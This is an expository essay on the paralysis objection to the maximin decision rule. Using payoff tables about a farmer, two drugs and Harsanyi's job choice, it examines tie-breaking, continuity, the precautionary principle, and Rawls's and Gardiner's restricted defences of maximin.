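# The paralysis objection to maximin, and whether leximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule answer it

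## How maximin works, and two examples used throughout

Maximin, short for "maximize the minimum", is a rule for choosing when the outcome depends on something the chooser does not know. An agent who follows it takes the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers have all used the rule. The paralysis objection concerns choices in which every option could end in catastrophe. If the worst cases are all equally bad, maximin ranks the options equally, even when one catastrophe is far less likely than another. Decision theorists have proposed several similar rules that might keep maximin's caution without the paralysis.

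### Acts, states and payoffs

A decision problem consists of acts, which are the agent's options, and states, which are the ways the world might be that the agent does not control. An act and a state together fix an outcome, and a utility is a number for how good that outcome is for the agent. Luce and Raiffa (2012), in *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, a chapter from 1957, say the difficulty is that the agent must pick one act from a list, and how desirable each act is depends on which "state of nature" prevails. A payoff table has a row for each act and a column for each state. For someone leaving the house, the rows might be "take the umbrella" and "leave it", and the columns "rain" and "no rain".

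What the agent knows about the states determines which rules the agent can use. Under risk, the agent has a probability for each state, and the standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its state. An act that yields a utility of 10 with probability one quarter and 2 with probability three quarters has an expected utility of 4. Under ignorance, the agent can list the states but has no probabilities for them, and so cannot calculate expected utility. Much of the older literature calls this "uncertainty". Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, finds that label unfortunate because it seems to cover risk as well. The article *‘We simply do not know’* mentions two possible cases of ignorance from current debate: some people think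 that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe to which nobody can assign a probability, and others think the same of climate change.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that such situations exist, holding that an agent can always assign probabilities to the states. His reason is that all the rules for deciding without probabilities, including maximin, are terrible. Even on his view the rules are worth studying, since their failures are his argument for probabilities.

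### The rule

Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of act *a* in state *s*. Maximin takes two steps: find the smallest entry in each row, then choose the row where that entry is largest. In symbols, the agent looks for the act that achieves

max over *a* of [ min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*) ].

Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, works through a table with three acts and five states:

| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | Worst |
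|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| x2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Decision theorists call the figure in the last column the act's security level, because the agent gets at least that much whatever happens. Maximin selects x1, although each of the other acts beats it in three of the five states. When the entries are losses, the same reasoning gives minimax, which selects the act whose largest loss is smallest. Statisticians usually use this form.

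### Where it comes from

Worst-case reasoning has roots in the eighteenth century, when Johann Heinrich Lambert proposed adjusting survey measurements so as to minimize the largest error. As a rule of choice, though, maximin grew out of game theory. John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), studied games between two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a zero-sum game it makes sense to expect the worst, since the opponent is trying to bring it about. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, illustrates the point with penalty kicks. The entries are the goals a kicker can expect from ten attempts:

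| Kicker shoots | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Always shooting right, or always left, guarantees the kicker at least 5 goals in ten, while always shooting down the middle guarantees only 3. The keeper, reasoning the same way, stays in the middle and concedes at most 8. These choices are not stable, because a keeper who knows that every shot goes right will dive right. Both players can improve their guarantees by randomizing. A kicker who shoots right and left with probability 0.416 each, and down the middle with probability 0.168, can expect a little over 7 goals in ten whatever the keeper does. A keeper who uses the same probabilities can hold the kicker to that number. Von Neumann proved that the two guarantees are equal in every finite zero-sum game if the players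 may randomize, a result known as the minimax theorem.

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the idea into statistics. His 1939 paper treated estimation and hypothesis testing as one kind of problem, in which the statistician must make a decision without knowing some parameter of the world, θ, and a wrong decision brings a loss. The risk of a procedure δ, written *r*(θ, δ), is its average loss over the data that θ might produce. A minimax procedure makes the largest value of *r*(θ, δ), over all θ, as small as possible (Schneeweiss, 2005, *Abraham Wald*). Wald wanted a solution that did not require probabilities for θ itself. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, he thought that these often did not exist, or that the experimenter did not know them.

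Giocoli traces the first description of a statistical problem as a "game against Nature" to a paper Wald published in 1945, a year after von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on games. The statistician picks a procedure, nature picks θ, and nature gains whatever the statistician loses. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), Wald proved new theorems about zero-sum games and used them to show that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Harold Freeman's entry *Abraham Wald* (2008) in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences records a disagreement over how much Wald's 1939 paper owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper. Wald certainly knew von Neumann's work before he left Europe.

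In a passage of his 1950 book that Giocoli quotes, Wald granted that we can hardly suppose nature wants to maximize the statistician's risk, and claimed only that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. This argument is weak, because the reason to expect the worst in a real zero-sum game is the opponent's motive, and without that motive the rule needs another justification. Giocoli reads Wald as caring more about the mathematics that minimax made possible than about the rule as practical advice. The mathematics also connects the rule to probabilities. Schneeweiss explains that, under suitable conditions, a minimax procedure is also the best procedure for someone who assigns the least favourable probabilities to the states.

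The game against nature also differs from a penalty kick because, in Sniedovich's version, the agent moves first and nature responds with the worst state for the chosen act. The resulting pair of act and state need not be stable. For example, suppose one act has payoffs (2, 3) in the first and second states, and another has payoffs (4, 1). Maximin selects (2, 3), and nature responds with the first state. An agent who knew that the first state was coming would switch to (4, 1).

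### Why it appealed

Much of maximin's appeal is that the agent needs to know little. The agent doesn't need a view about which states are more likely. To find the worst outcome in each row, and the best of those, the agent only has to be able to say which of two outcomes is better. Changing a 90 in the table to 9,000 therefore doesn't change the choice if the order of the outcomes stays the same. The lecture notes *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* point out that rules that average payoffs also need the distances between the numbers to mean something. The sizes of the numbers matter for maximin too once a player randomizes, as the kicker does, or a statistician averages losses over possible data, as Wald did.

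Economists still find uses for maximin. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out that a maximin player needs to know only his or her own payoffs, while a player looking for an equilibrium also needs to know the opponent's. Maximin strategies are also easy to compute by linear programming, whereas Hargreaves Heap and Seven know of no comparably fast general method for finding equilibria in two-player games. Maximin players can also get more than the minimum they are guaranteed. The paper shows that in some games with room for mutual gain, two maximin players each end up with more than two equilibrium players would.

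Guaranteeing the floor can be expensive, however. Sniedovich imagines a choice between five levels of protection for a public facility exposed to natural disasters. The highest level costs $12 million and prevents all damage in each of five scenarios. The next level down costs $6 million and allows damage only in the worst scenario, where the total cost rises to $13 million. Minimax selects the $12 million project, which costs $1 million less in the worst scenario but $6 million more in each of the other four. One can regard the extra cost as an insurance premium, or as evidence that the rule is too conservative. The rule still picks a project here, whereas the paralysis objection concerns cases in which it cannot pick one.

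### The two tables

In the shared-catastrophe table, one state is ruinous whatever the agent does. A farmer can plant melons (A), plant potatoes (B) or leave the field bare (C). The year may bring a flood that destroys the farm (s1), a hot summer (s2) or a cool one (s3).

| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | −100 | 50 | 40 |
| C | −100 | 0 | 0 |

In the separate-catastrophes table, each act leads to catastrophe in a different state. A patient must take one of two drugs, D or E. Drug D kills people with a very rare gene variant (s1), and drug E kills people with a common one (s2). People with neither variant (s3) recover on either drug.

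| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the state | one in a million | one half | just under one half |
| D | −100 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 50 | −100 | 50 |

The worst entry in every row of both tables is −100, so maximin ranks all the options in each table equally. The drug table includes chances to show what maximin ignores. A patient who knows these chances is, strictly speaking, choosing under risk. Without them, the same payoffs describe a decision under ignorance, and swapping the labels of s1 and s2 turns the rows for D and E into each other. It is then hard for any rule that treats the states alike to rank one drug above the other.

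Each act in these tables is a single row, so tossing a coin to choose between rows doesn't count as an act. Allowing it would make no difference for the farmer, since every mixture still yields −100 in a flood, but it would for the patient. A fair coin toss between D and E has an average payoff of −25 in s1, −25 in s2 and 50 in s3, so scoring mixtures by their average payoff, as von Neumann did, raises the worst case from −100 to −25. But the patient takes only one of the drugs, and the worst thing that can happen after the toss is still death. The even split also ignores that one drug is lethal to half of all patients and the other to almost none.

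### Rival rules and some tests for them

The main alternatives are leximin, which breaks maximin's ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes; minimax regret, which measures each act against the best one available; Hurwicz's rule, which gives some weight to the best outcome; Laplace's rule, which treats all states as equally likely; and maximin expected utility, which uses a set of probability distributions. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) evaluates such rules axiomatically, by stating the conditions a good rule should meet and checking which rules meet them. Three conditions matter most for the dispute over maximin.

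Statewise dominance requires an agent to prefer one act to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Potatoes (−100, 50, 40) dominate the bare field (−100, 0, 0) because they do equally badly in a flood and better in either kind of summer. Gustafsson calls this the strong form of the principle. The weak form applies only when one act is better in every state.

State splitting means describing one state as two with identical outcomes. The farmer might divide "flood" into "flood on a weekday" and "flood at the weekend", which turns A from (−100, 90, 10) into (−100, −100, 90, 10). A rule is invariant if such a change never alters its ranking. Invariance matters because the choice between the coarse and the fine description seems arbitrary, and a ranking that depends on it would be arbitrary too. Maximin is invariant because repeating an entry doesn't change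 the row's minimum.

A ranking of acts is menu-dependent if making a third act available can change the order of the first two. A diner has menu-dependent preferences if she prefers soup to salad, but prefers salad to soup once she hears that there is also pie. Maximin is never menu-dependent, because an act's security level depends only on its own row.

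## The objection: maximin cannot rank actions that all risk catastrophe

Maximin ranks the farmer's three options equal and the patient's two drugs equal, and critics object to each tie for a different reason. In the farmer's case, maximin ignores differences in payoff that anyone can see without knowing how likely a flood is. In the patient's case, it ignores how likely each catastrophe is. It helps to separate these objections because a new rule could meet only one of them, and a defender of maximin who can answer the objection about likelihood may have no answer to the one about payoffs.

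### Ties with a pointless act

Melons and potatoes both dominate the bare field, because a farmer who plants either crop is no worse off in a flood and better off in any summer. Maximin still ranks the bare field equal to both.

This argument doesn't depend on probability. The farmer may think a flood likely or unlikely, or have no opinion, and planting something still dominates planting nothing. A defender of maximin therefore can't excuse the tie between planting and not planting by saying that the farmer doesn't know the chances. The tie between melons and potatoes is easier to accept. Melons do better in a hot summer and potatoes in a cool one, so a farmer with no idea which is coming might reasonably have no preference, whereas there is no state in which a bare field does better than a planted one.

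Maximin respects the weak form of statewise dominance. If one act is better than another in every state, its worst outcome is also better, so maximin ranks it higher. Maximin also never ranks a dominated act above the act that dominates it, but it ranks the two equal when they have the same worst outcome. One shared catastrophe is enough to cause such a tie. If the farmer's table had a thousand columns, and melons beat the bare field by 90 in all of them except the flood, maximin would still rank the two equal.

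Shared catastrophes are also easy to find. An asteroid strike or an undiagnosed fatal illness may kill the farmer whatever the crop, so it belongs in every row of the table. Maximin ranks every act equal once the list of states includes a disaster that the agent can't influence and that is at least as bad as anything the agent could bring about. An agent who thinks harder about what might go wrong is more likely to list such a disaster, and so gets less help from the rule.

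### Ties with a far more dangerous act

Drug D kills about one in every million people who take it, and drug E kills about half. Neither drug dominates the other, since E is better for the rare patient whom D would kill. The reason to take D is that it is far less likely to kill, but under maximin every possible outcome counts in full, however unlikely it is.

Ignoring likelihood can also lead to a bad choice when there is no tie. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option. If the first scenario has a probability of 0.99, the agent gives up an almost certain gain of 8 to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1. *‘We simply do not know’*, a 2024 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives a starker example. One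 option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option, even though it is certain to turn out badly.

Sunstein doesn't regard this case as a refutation. He replies that maximin's supporters recommend it for situations in which nobody can assign probabilities, so there are no percentages to ignore. The reply has some force, because without probabilities the rows for D and E differ only in the labels of the states, and a tie between them looks reasonable. But people usually know something about how likely the outcomes are. A patient may have no figure for either gene variant and still know that one is very rare and the other common. Sunstein grants that a version of the objection could succeed when the agent knows a range,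 for instance that the probability of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%. The complaint about likelihood therefore grows stronger the more the agent knows, unlike the complaint about the bare field, which holds even for an agent who knows nothing.

By one modest standard, maximin isn't cautious enough about the two drugs. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a condition that he thought every supporter of precaution should accept. If two acts could each lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, neither outcome is negligibly unlikely, and one is sufficiently more likely than the other, then the agent should prefer the act whose fatal outcome is less likely. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) criticizes the condition for comparing only the most likely fatal outcome of each act, but this doesn't affect the drugs, which have only one fatal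 outcome each. If D's risk rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, too high to dismiss as negligible, Peterson's condition would require the patient to prefer D, while maximin would still rank the drugs equal.

### Harsanyi's two jobs

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the best-known example of maximin going wrong. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls had argued that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society would reason by maximin. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, answered that the rule leads to absurd decisions. He imagines someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying, and the plane might crash.

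| | Plane crashes | Plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | alive, poor job | alive, poor job |
| Chicago job | dead | alive, excellent job |

Maximin selects the New York job, because a poor job is better than death. The same reasoning would stop a person from ever crossing a street to reach something worth having. Clarke (2009) notes in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* that Rawls did not dispute the verdict on this example and held that maximin applies only under special conditions that the example doesn't meet.

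Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity. If there is any chance of a crash, the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, and maximin selects New York, whether that chance is one in ten or one in ten billion. If the chance is exactly zero, the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is an excellent job, and maximin selects Chicago. The agent's preference therefore reverses between a chance too small to measure and no chance at all. Continuity requires that someone who prefers the Chicago job when the flight is perfectly safe still prefer it when the chance of a crash is small enough. Maximizing expected utility, which Harsanyi favoured, meets this requirement because it gives a catastrophe less weight as its probability falls.

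Some people would reject continuity where death is concerned. Boyer-Kassem argues against a related condition, on which some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome always exactly offsets a shift in likelihood from a better non-fatal outcome to a worse one. He says the idea behind precaution is that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can compensate for the risk of them. Someone who holds this view has a reason to stay in New York, but the view doesn't support maximin's ranking of the two drugs. Both drugs carry a risk of death, and they differ in how large that risk is. Someone who won't accept a greater risk of death for any benefit ought to care a great deal about which drug carries the smaller risk.

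Harsanyi's example also relies on a simplification. He sets the chance of dying in New York to zero, so that staying put is the one option free of catastrophe. Maximin then always recommends staying put, which is paralysis by inaction. Yet people in New York die in traffic and from heart attacks, and adding such a death changes the table:

| | Plane crashes | Fatal accident in New York | Neither |
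|---|---|---|---|
| New York job | alive, poor job | dead | alive, poor job |
| Chicago job | dead | alive, excellent job | alive, excellent job |

The worst outcome of both jobs is now death, as it is for both drugs, so maximin ranks the jobs equally. This is an improvement in one respect, since maximin no longer rules out the better job, but it still gives no reason to choose it. The rule's advice also depends on whether the chance of a fatal accident in New York is exactly zero or merely tiny, so continuity fails here too. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, holds that precaution has to apply symmetrically. To be consistent, anyone who counts the remote dangers of going to Chicago must also count those of staying, and maximin then produces a tie.

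An agent could avoid the tie by ignoring any danger whose probability is below some threshold. Regulators use thresholds like this, and Boyer-Kassem observes that without one, precaution would extend to every far-fetched possibility and would be paralysing. If the threshold is one in a hundred thousand, the patient can ignore D's risk of one in a million, and maximin then selects D. But the patient needs some idea of the probabilities to apply the threshold, and options with risks of 1% and 50% would still tie because both risks are above it. A threshold also only moves the jump that Harsanyi complained of, since a danger counts in full just above the threshold and not at all just below it. Hansson finds it difficult to say on principle where the threshold should be.

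### When every course is forbidden

Critics of environmental regulation have argued that the precautionary principle, a family of rules for regulating risk, leads to paralysis, an argument that sounds much like the objection to maximin. In its weak versions, the principle holds only that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts these versions but criticizes a strong one, which demands regulation of anything that might harm people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The risk must have some scientific plausibility, but very little is enough.

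Sunstein argues that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. One of his cases is arsenic in drinking water. The United States allowed 50 parts per billion and was considering a limit of 10. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year, so the principle forbids keeping it. The new limit would cost more than $200 million a year, and some researchers think that expensive regulation kills people by making them poorer. On a low-end estimate of one death for every $7 million, the new limit might cause as many as 30 deaths a year. It might also drive people from public water supplies to private wells, which can contain even more arsenic. So the principle forbids the new limit too.

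In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), a longer treatment, Sunstein finds the same pattern in many other areas. Strict testing protects patients from dangerous medicines but deprives other patients of medicines that would have saved them. Banning nuclear power removes the risk of a nuclear accident but probably increases the use of coal. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), Sunstein called the strong principle incoherent because "it condemns the very steps that it requires."

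Many people believe that the principle guides them, even if it forbids everything. Clarke argues that this is because they apply it to one proposal at a time. Someone who asks only whether a new technology might be dangerous concludes that it should be stopped, without asking whether stopping it might also be dangerous. Sunstein adds that people feel losses more keenly than missed gains and tend to think of nature as benign. Both habits make the existing state of affairs look safe, much as Harsanyi's simplification made New York look safe. The principle recommends inaction only when people leave out the dangers of inaction, and it recommends no option once they include them.

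Defenders of precaution have accused Sunstein of attacking a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are usually unequal. Limiting the principle to severe dangers doesn't help in cases like the farmer's and the patient's, where every option carries a severe danger. Pointing out that one danger is greater is a better answer, but a rule that compares options in this way is a different kind of rule from the one Sunstein criticized.

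The difference is important for maximin. A rule of the kind Sunstein had in mind fixes a level of harm, *c*, and permits an act only if its worst outcome is better than *c*. In symbols, act *a* is permissible only if

min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*) > *c*.

If every act has a worst outcome at or below *c*, the strong precautionary principle prohibits them all, which is paralysis by prohibition. With *c* at −100, the farmer may not plant melons, plant potatoes or leave the field bare, and the patient, who must take one of the drugs, may not take either. Maximin permits any act whose worst outcome is at least as good as that of every other act, even if that outcome is at or below *c*. A finite list of acts always contains at least one such act. Clarke likewise writes that a principle based on maximin avoids the paradox because it compares policies and selects one. In the arsenic case, if the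 estimates of 100 and 30 deaths are the worst cases, maximin selects the new limit. In the farmer's case, it permits all three acts.

However, the guarantee assumes that the agent can say which of two worst outcomes is worse. Clarke mentions a choice between a policy that risks extreme global warming and one that risks extreme famine, where people may have no rational way to compare the two. An agent who can't compare them can't carry out maximin's second step, and the same difficulty would affect any rule that ranks outcomes.

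Sunstein's argument therefore doesn't show that maximin forbids every option. His 2024 article defends maximin as reasonable for some choices in which nobody can assign probabilities. Maximin and the strong precautionary principle both ignore likelihood. Sunstein's example is the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. People took many precautions against being shot, and he thinks it highly likely that some of these, such as extra driving, increased their danger. Both the sniper and the road could kill them, so they needed the probabilities to know which to worry about.

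Boyer-Kassem distinguishes rules that contradict themselves, by requiring and forbidding the same act, from consistent rules that conflict with other requirements of good decision making. Maximin is consistent, but it conflicts with the strong form of statewise dominance in the farmer's case and with continuity in Harsanyi's. A defender of maximin therefore has to explain why the agent should give up those requirements rather than maximin.

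### Is a tie harmless?

A supporter of maximin might answer that a tie is harmless. Shoppers who can't choose between two identical tins of soup simply take one. If maximin ranks several acts equal, the agent may likewise take any of them.

This is a good answer for the tins, because the shopper loses nothing whichever one she takes. But the farmer can lose a whole year's crop by taking the bare field, and gains nothing in any state. In the medical case, drug E is as good a choice as drug D by maximin's standard. If a million patients follow maximin and toss a coin to break the tie, about 500,000 take E and about 250,000 of those die. If all of them take D, about one dies.

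Not every agent will break a tie by tossing a coin. People and organizations often carry on as they are until they have a reason to change, and a tie gives them none. A farmer who plants only when the rule favours planting will leave the field bare every year if planting and not planting always tie. A tie can therefore lead to inaction even though maximin does not rank inaction above acting.

Maximin ranks drugs D and E exactly equal, though a more careful supporter might say that it only narrows the list of options and leaves the agent free to choose among the remaining acts on other grounds. Suppose that the maker of E starts paying a modest sum to the family of anyone the drug kills, which raises E's worst outcome from −100 to −99. Maximin now selects E, even though E kills half its users. If the rule had left the comparison between the drugs open, a modest payment could hardly have settled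 it. The payment is decisive because maximin had ranked the drugs equal, so any improvement to the worst outcome of either one breaks the tie.

The farmer's tie is just as fragile. A farmer who has planted loses the seed in a flood as well as the farm. If that lowers the flood payoff to −101 for both melons and potatoes, neither crop dominates the bare field any longer, because the bare field is better by 1 in a flood. Maximin then selects the bare field and gives up a harvest worth as much as 90 to save the price of the seed. It also rules out paying 1 for a perfect forecast of the summer weather, because the fee would make a flood slightly worse. A tie-breaking rule can't help in these cases, because there is no tie. Exact ties may be rare, since real catastrophes are seldom equally bad. But when one catastrophe is slightly worse than another, maximin bases the whole choice on that difference.

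## The defence: maximin only under special conditions

The best-known defenders of maximin agree that it is a bad general rule. Rawls wrote that it "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*), and he recommended it only in unusual circumstances. On this view, the examples of the farmer, the patient and Harsanyi's job-seeker do not count against maximin, because none of the three should have used it.

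### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls gave his own example of maximin going wrong. One lottery pays either 0 or 1,000, and another pays either 0.001 or 1. Maximin selects the second because its worst payoff is higher. For almost anyone this choice is absurd. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone needs 0.001 to stay alive. That person has good reason to choose the second lottery, which guarantees survival, even though doing so gives up a chance at 1,000.

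Rawls thought that maximin is reasonable when three conditions hold together:

- The agent has no reliable probabilities for the states.
- Maximin guarantees a minimum that the agent can live with, and the agent cares little for anything above it.
- The other acts have outcomes that the agent could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the choice of principles of justice meets all three conditions. The people choosing don't know who they will be in the society they are designing, and they can't choose again. His principles guarantee everyone basic liberties, fair opportunities and a social minimum, whereas a society that maximizes utility might take these from some people if others gained enough. In later work he rested the argument mainly on the acceptable minimum and the unacceptable alternatives, and only slightly on the lack of probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*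 (2023) likewise argues that worst-case reasoning is better justified by giving bad outcomes extra attention, even when their probabilities are exact, than by a dislike of unknown probabilities. But maximin considers only the worst outcomes, and one can give bad outcomes extra attention without ignoring the rest.

Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, explains why the conditions would support the rule. Rawls had used a table showing the payoffs of three acts in "primary goods", such as income and opportunities. Hubin adds the utility each amount might have for someone who needs 5 units and cares little for more. Each cell below shows the amount of goods, then its utility.

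| Act | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 → −7 | 8 → 5.3 | 12 → 5.7 |
| d2 | −8 → −8 | 7 → 5.2 | 14 → 5.9 |
| d3 | 5 → 5 | 6 → 5.1 | 8 → 5.3 |

Maximin selects d3, which can leave the agent with as many as 6 fewer units of goods than another act would. In utility, however, d3 is never more than 0.6 worse than any alternative, and in c1 it is at least 12 better. Hubin calls an act like d3 quasi-dominant because it is roughly as good as every alternative in every state and vastly better in some state. Choosing a quasi-dominant act seems reasonable, but because d3 does slightly worse in c2 and c3, the agent must have grounds for thinking that the chance of c1 is not negligible. So even the case that suits maximin best requires some judgement of likelihood.

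Hubin doubts that Rawls's own case is like this. For the argument to work, each gain above the minimum must be worth at least as much as all later gains put together. Hubin observes that most Americans have more than any reasonable minimum, yet still care whether a raise is $500 or $5,000. If the minimum were set so high that people stopped caring about more, no principle of justice could guarantee it to everyone.

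Another of Hubin's criticisms applies beyond theories of justice. If the agent mainly wants an acceptable minimum, many rules will secure it. The philosopher R. M. Hare, for example, suggested guaranteeing the minimum and then maximizing utility. Suppose one act yields 5, 6 or 8 units of goods and another yields 4, 22 or 36. If 4 units are enough, the second act looks better, but maximin selects the first. Rawls's conditions support avoiding unacceptable outcomes when possible, and maximin is only one way to do that.

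### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He starts with a choice between option A, which leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B, which leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, and few people would disagree, because the extra $50 matters little and a slap on the wrist is tolerable, unlike being shot.

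The example depends on the missing probabilities. Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that A might look better if it had a 99.99999% chance of bringing the $100 and B had the same chance of bringing the slap. Gardiner's principle therefore calls for precautions against the worst case only when Rawls's conditions hold: the chance of disaster is unknown, the disaster would be unacceptable, and the gains from risking it matter little. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance.

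He thinks that climate change also meets the conditions, because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein disputes the claim about cost, arguing that following maximin would mean spending a great deal immediately and would probably raise energy prices enough to increase unemployment and poverty. It is hard to say that people care little about those losses.

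Genetically modified crops cause a similar difficulty. Supporters hope they will give the whole world a secure food supply. Opponents answer that the crops probably won't do so, or that other methods could. Gardiner takes these answers as arguments that we would lose little by giving up the crops. Clarke finds this reading implausible, because people who work so hard to show that food security doesn't depend on the crops evidently care about food security. He concludes that Gardiner's principle covers far fewer cases than advocates of precaution want to cover.

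One might instead read "cares little for gains" as a comparison, meaning that the disaster is so bad that no ordinary gain could outweigh it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a reading of this kind to Jonathan Aldred. This reading would let the principle apply to people who value food security highly, but it makes precaution much more demanding. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves impossibility results that illustrate how hard it is to reconcile precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

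### When the guaranteed minimum is a catastrophe

Let *t* be the worst payoff that the agent could live with. The defence of maximin works best when there is an act *a*\* such that

min over *s* of *u*(*a*\*, *s*) ≥ *t*, and min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*) < *t* for every other act *a*.

In words, *a*\* is safe and nothing else is. Gardiner's option B fits this description, and so does the lottery that guarantees survival.

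No act in either catastrophe table guarantees a minimum that a person can live with. The most the farmer can guarantee is −100, the loss of the farm, and the most the patient can guarantee is death. Both care a great deal about doing better, so the condition about the guaranteed minimum fails. The condition about unacceptable alternatives fails as well, because it is meant to contrast a safe act with dangerous ones, and here every act is dangerous. Rawls's conditions therefore never hold in the choices that the paralysis objection is about.

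This defence partly succeeds. Rawls and Gardiner can deny that maximin applies to the farm, so they don't have to accept that a bare field is as good as a planted one. But they don't say what the farmer should do instead, so the farmer is left with no rule in place of one that ranked all three acts equal. Such choices are not unusual, since it is easy to find a catastrophe that could happen whichever act one chooses.

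Hubin's quasi-dominance does give the farmer some guidance, though it conflicts with maximin. If a flood also destroys the seed, as before, melons yield (−101, 90, 10) and the bare field yields (−100, 0, 0), so maximin selects the bare field. But melons are only 1 worse in a flood and 90 better in a hot summer, so planting them quasi-dominates leaving the field bare. Unless hot summers are extremely unlikely, the argument for d3 in Rawls's table also supports planting. Quasi-dominance can't settle the patient's choice, because each drug is far better than the other in one of the three states.

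Not every supporter of maximin restricts it as Rawls and Gardiner do. Hansson treats it as a formal version of the precautionary principle, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a lake that seems to be dying. Scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would help. The chemical would do some harm, valued at −5, to land animals that drink the water, and the death of the lake is valued at −12.

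| | Only the chemical can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17, and Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice. But the lake may die under either option. If its death is unacceptable, Rawls's conditions fail, so Gardiner's principle does not support doing nothing. Hansson applies maximin more widely and so gets an answer, but if only the chemical could save the lake, following that answer means letting the lake die to spare the animals a smaller harm in a different state of the world.

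According to the encyclopedia, Greg Bognar has argued that the restricted principle is redundant. He says Laplace's rule, which treats the states as equally likely, leads to the same choices wherever Gardiner's conditions hold. For the farmer, Laplace's rule gives melons an average of 0, potatoes about −3 and the bare field about −33, so it ranks acts that Gardiner's principle leaves unranked. Critics reply that equal probabilities give a false impression of control when the agent knows nothing about the chances. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, but it doesn't give the farmer another way to rank those acts.

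### Which threats are realistic?

Gardiner adds to Rawls's three conditions a requirement that the outcomes under consideration be realistic. According to Hopster, everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree that precaution needs a realistic possibility, not "a far-fetched fantasy".

This requirement might reduce paralysis. If the farmer may ignore an asteroid strike, all the acts share one fewer catastrophe. But floods and undiagnosed illnesses are realistic, so many ties would remain.

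The harder problem is defining "realistic". According to Clarke, Gardiner admits to making little progress on this. Hansson has the same difficulty, but Hopster thinks the problem can be solved, at least for climate decisions.

The obvious way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones is by likelihood. Sunstein raises a problem with this in a footnote, which is that if people can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, they can already assign it some probability. He suggests that Gardiner must have in mind cases where people know that a danger is trivially unlikely but can't assign probabilities to the others. This is consistent, but it has the same drawback as the regulators' thresholds, because a judgement of likelihood rules out drug D's catastrophe before maximin is applied.

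Another way is to ask whether there are good scientific reasons to take a threat seriously. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik would judge this by criteria such as precedent, analogy and explanatory power. On his account, a threat can be plausible even if people think it all but impossible. This makes the filter less dependent on probability, but the filter can then no longer separate the drugs. If doctors understand how the rare gene variant makes D lethal, death from D is a plausible outcome even though it happens to one patient in a million, and maximin still ranks D equal to E.

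Hansson's demand for symmetry applies whatever the standard. In the climate debate, someone who includes a small chance of runaway warming should also include a comparably small chance that drastic economic change would bring down a government.

### What is lost by avoiding the worst case

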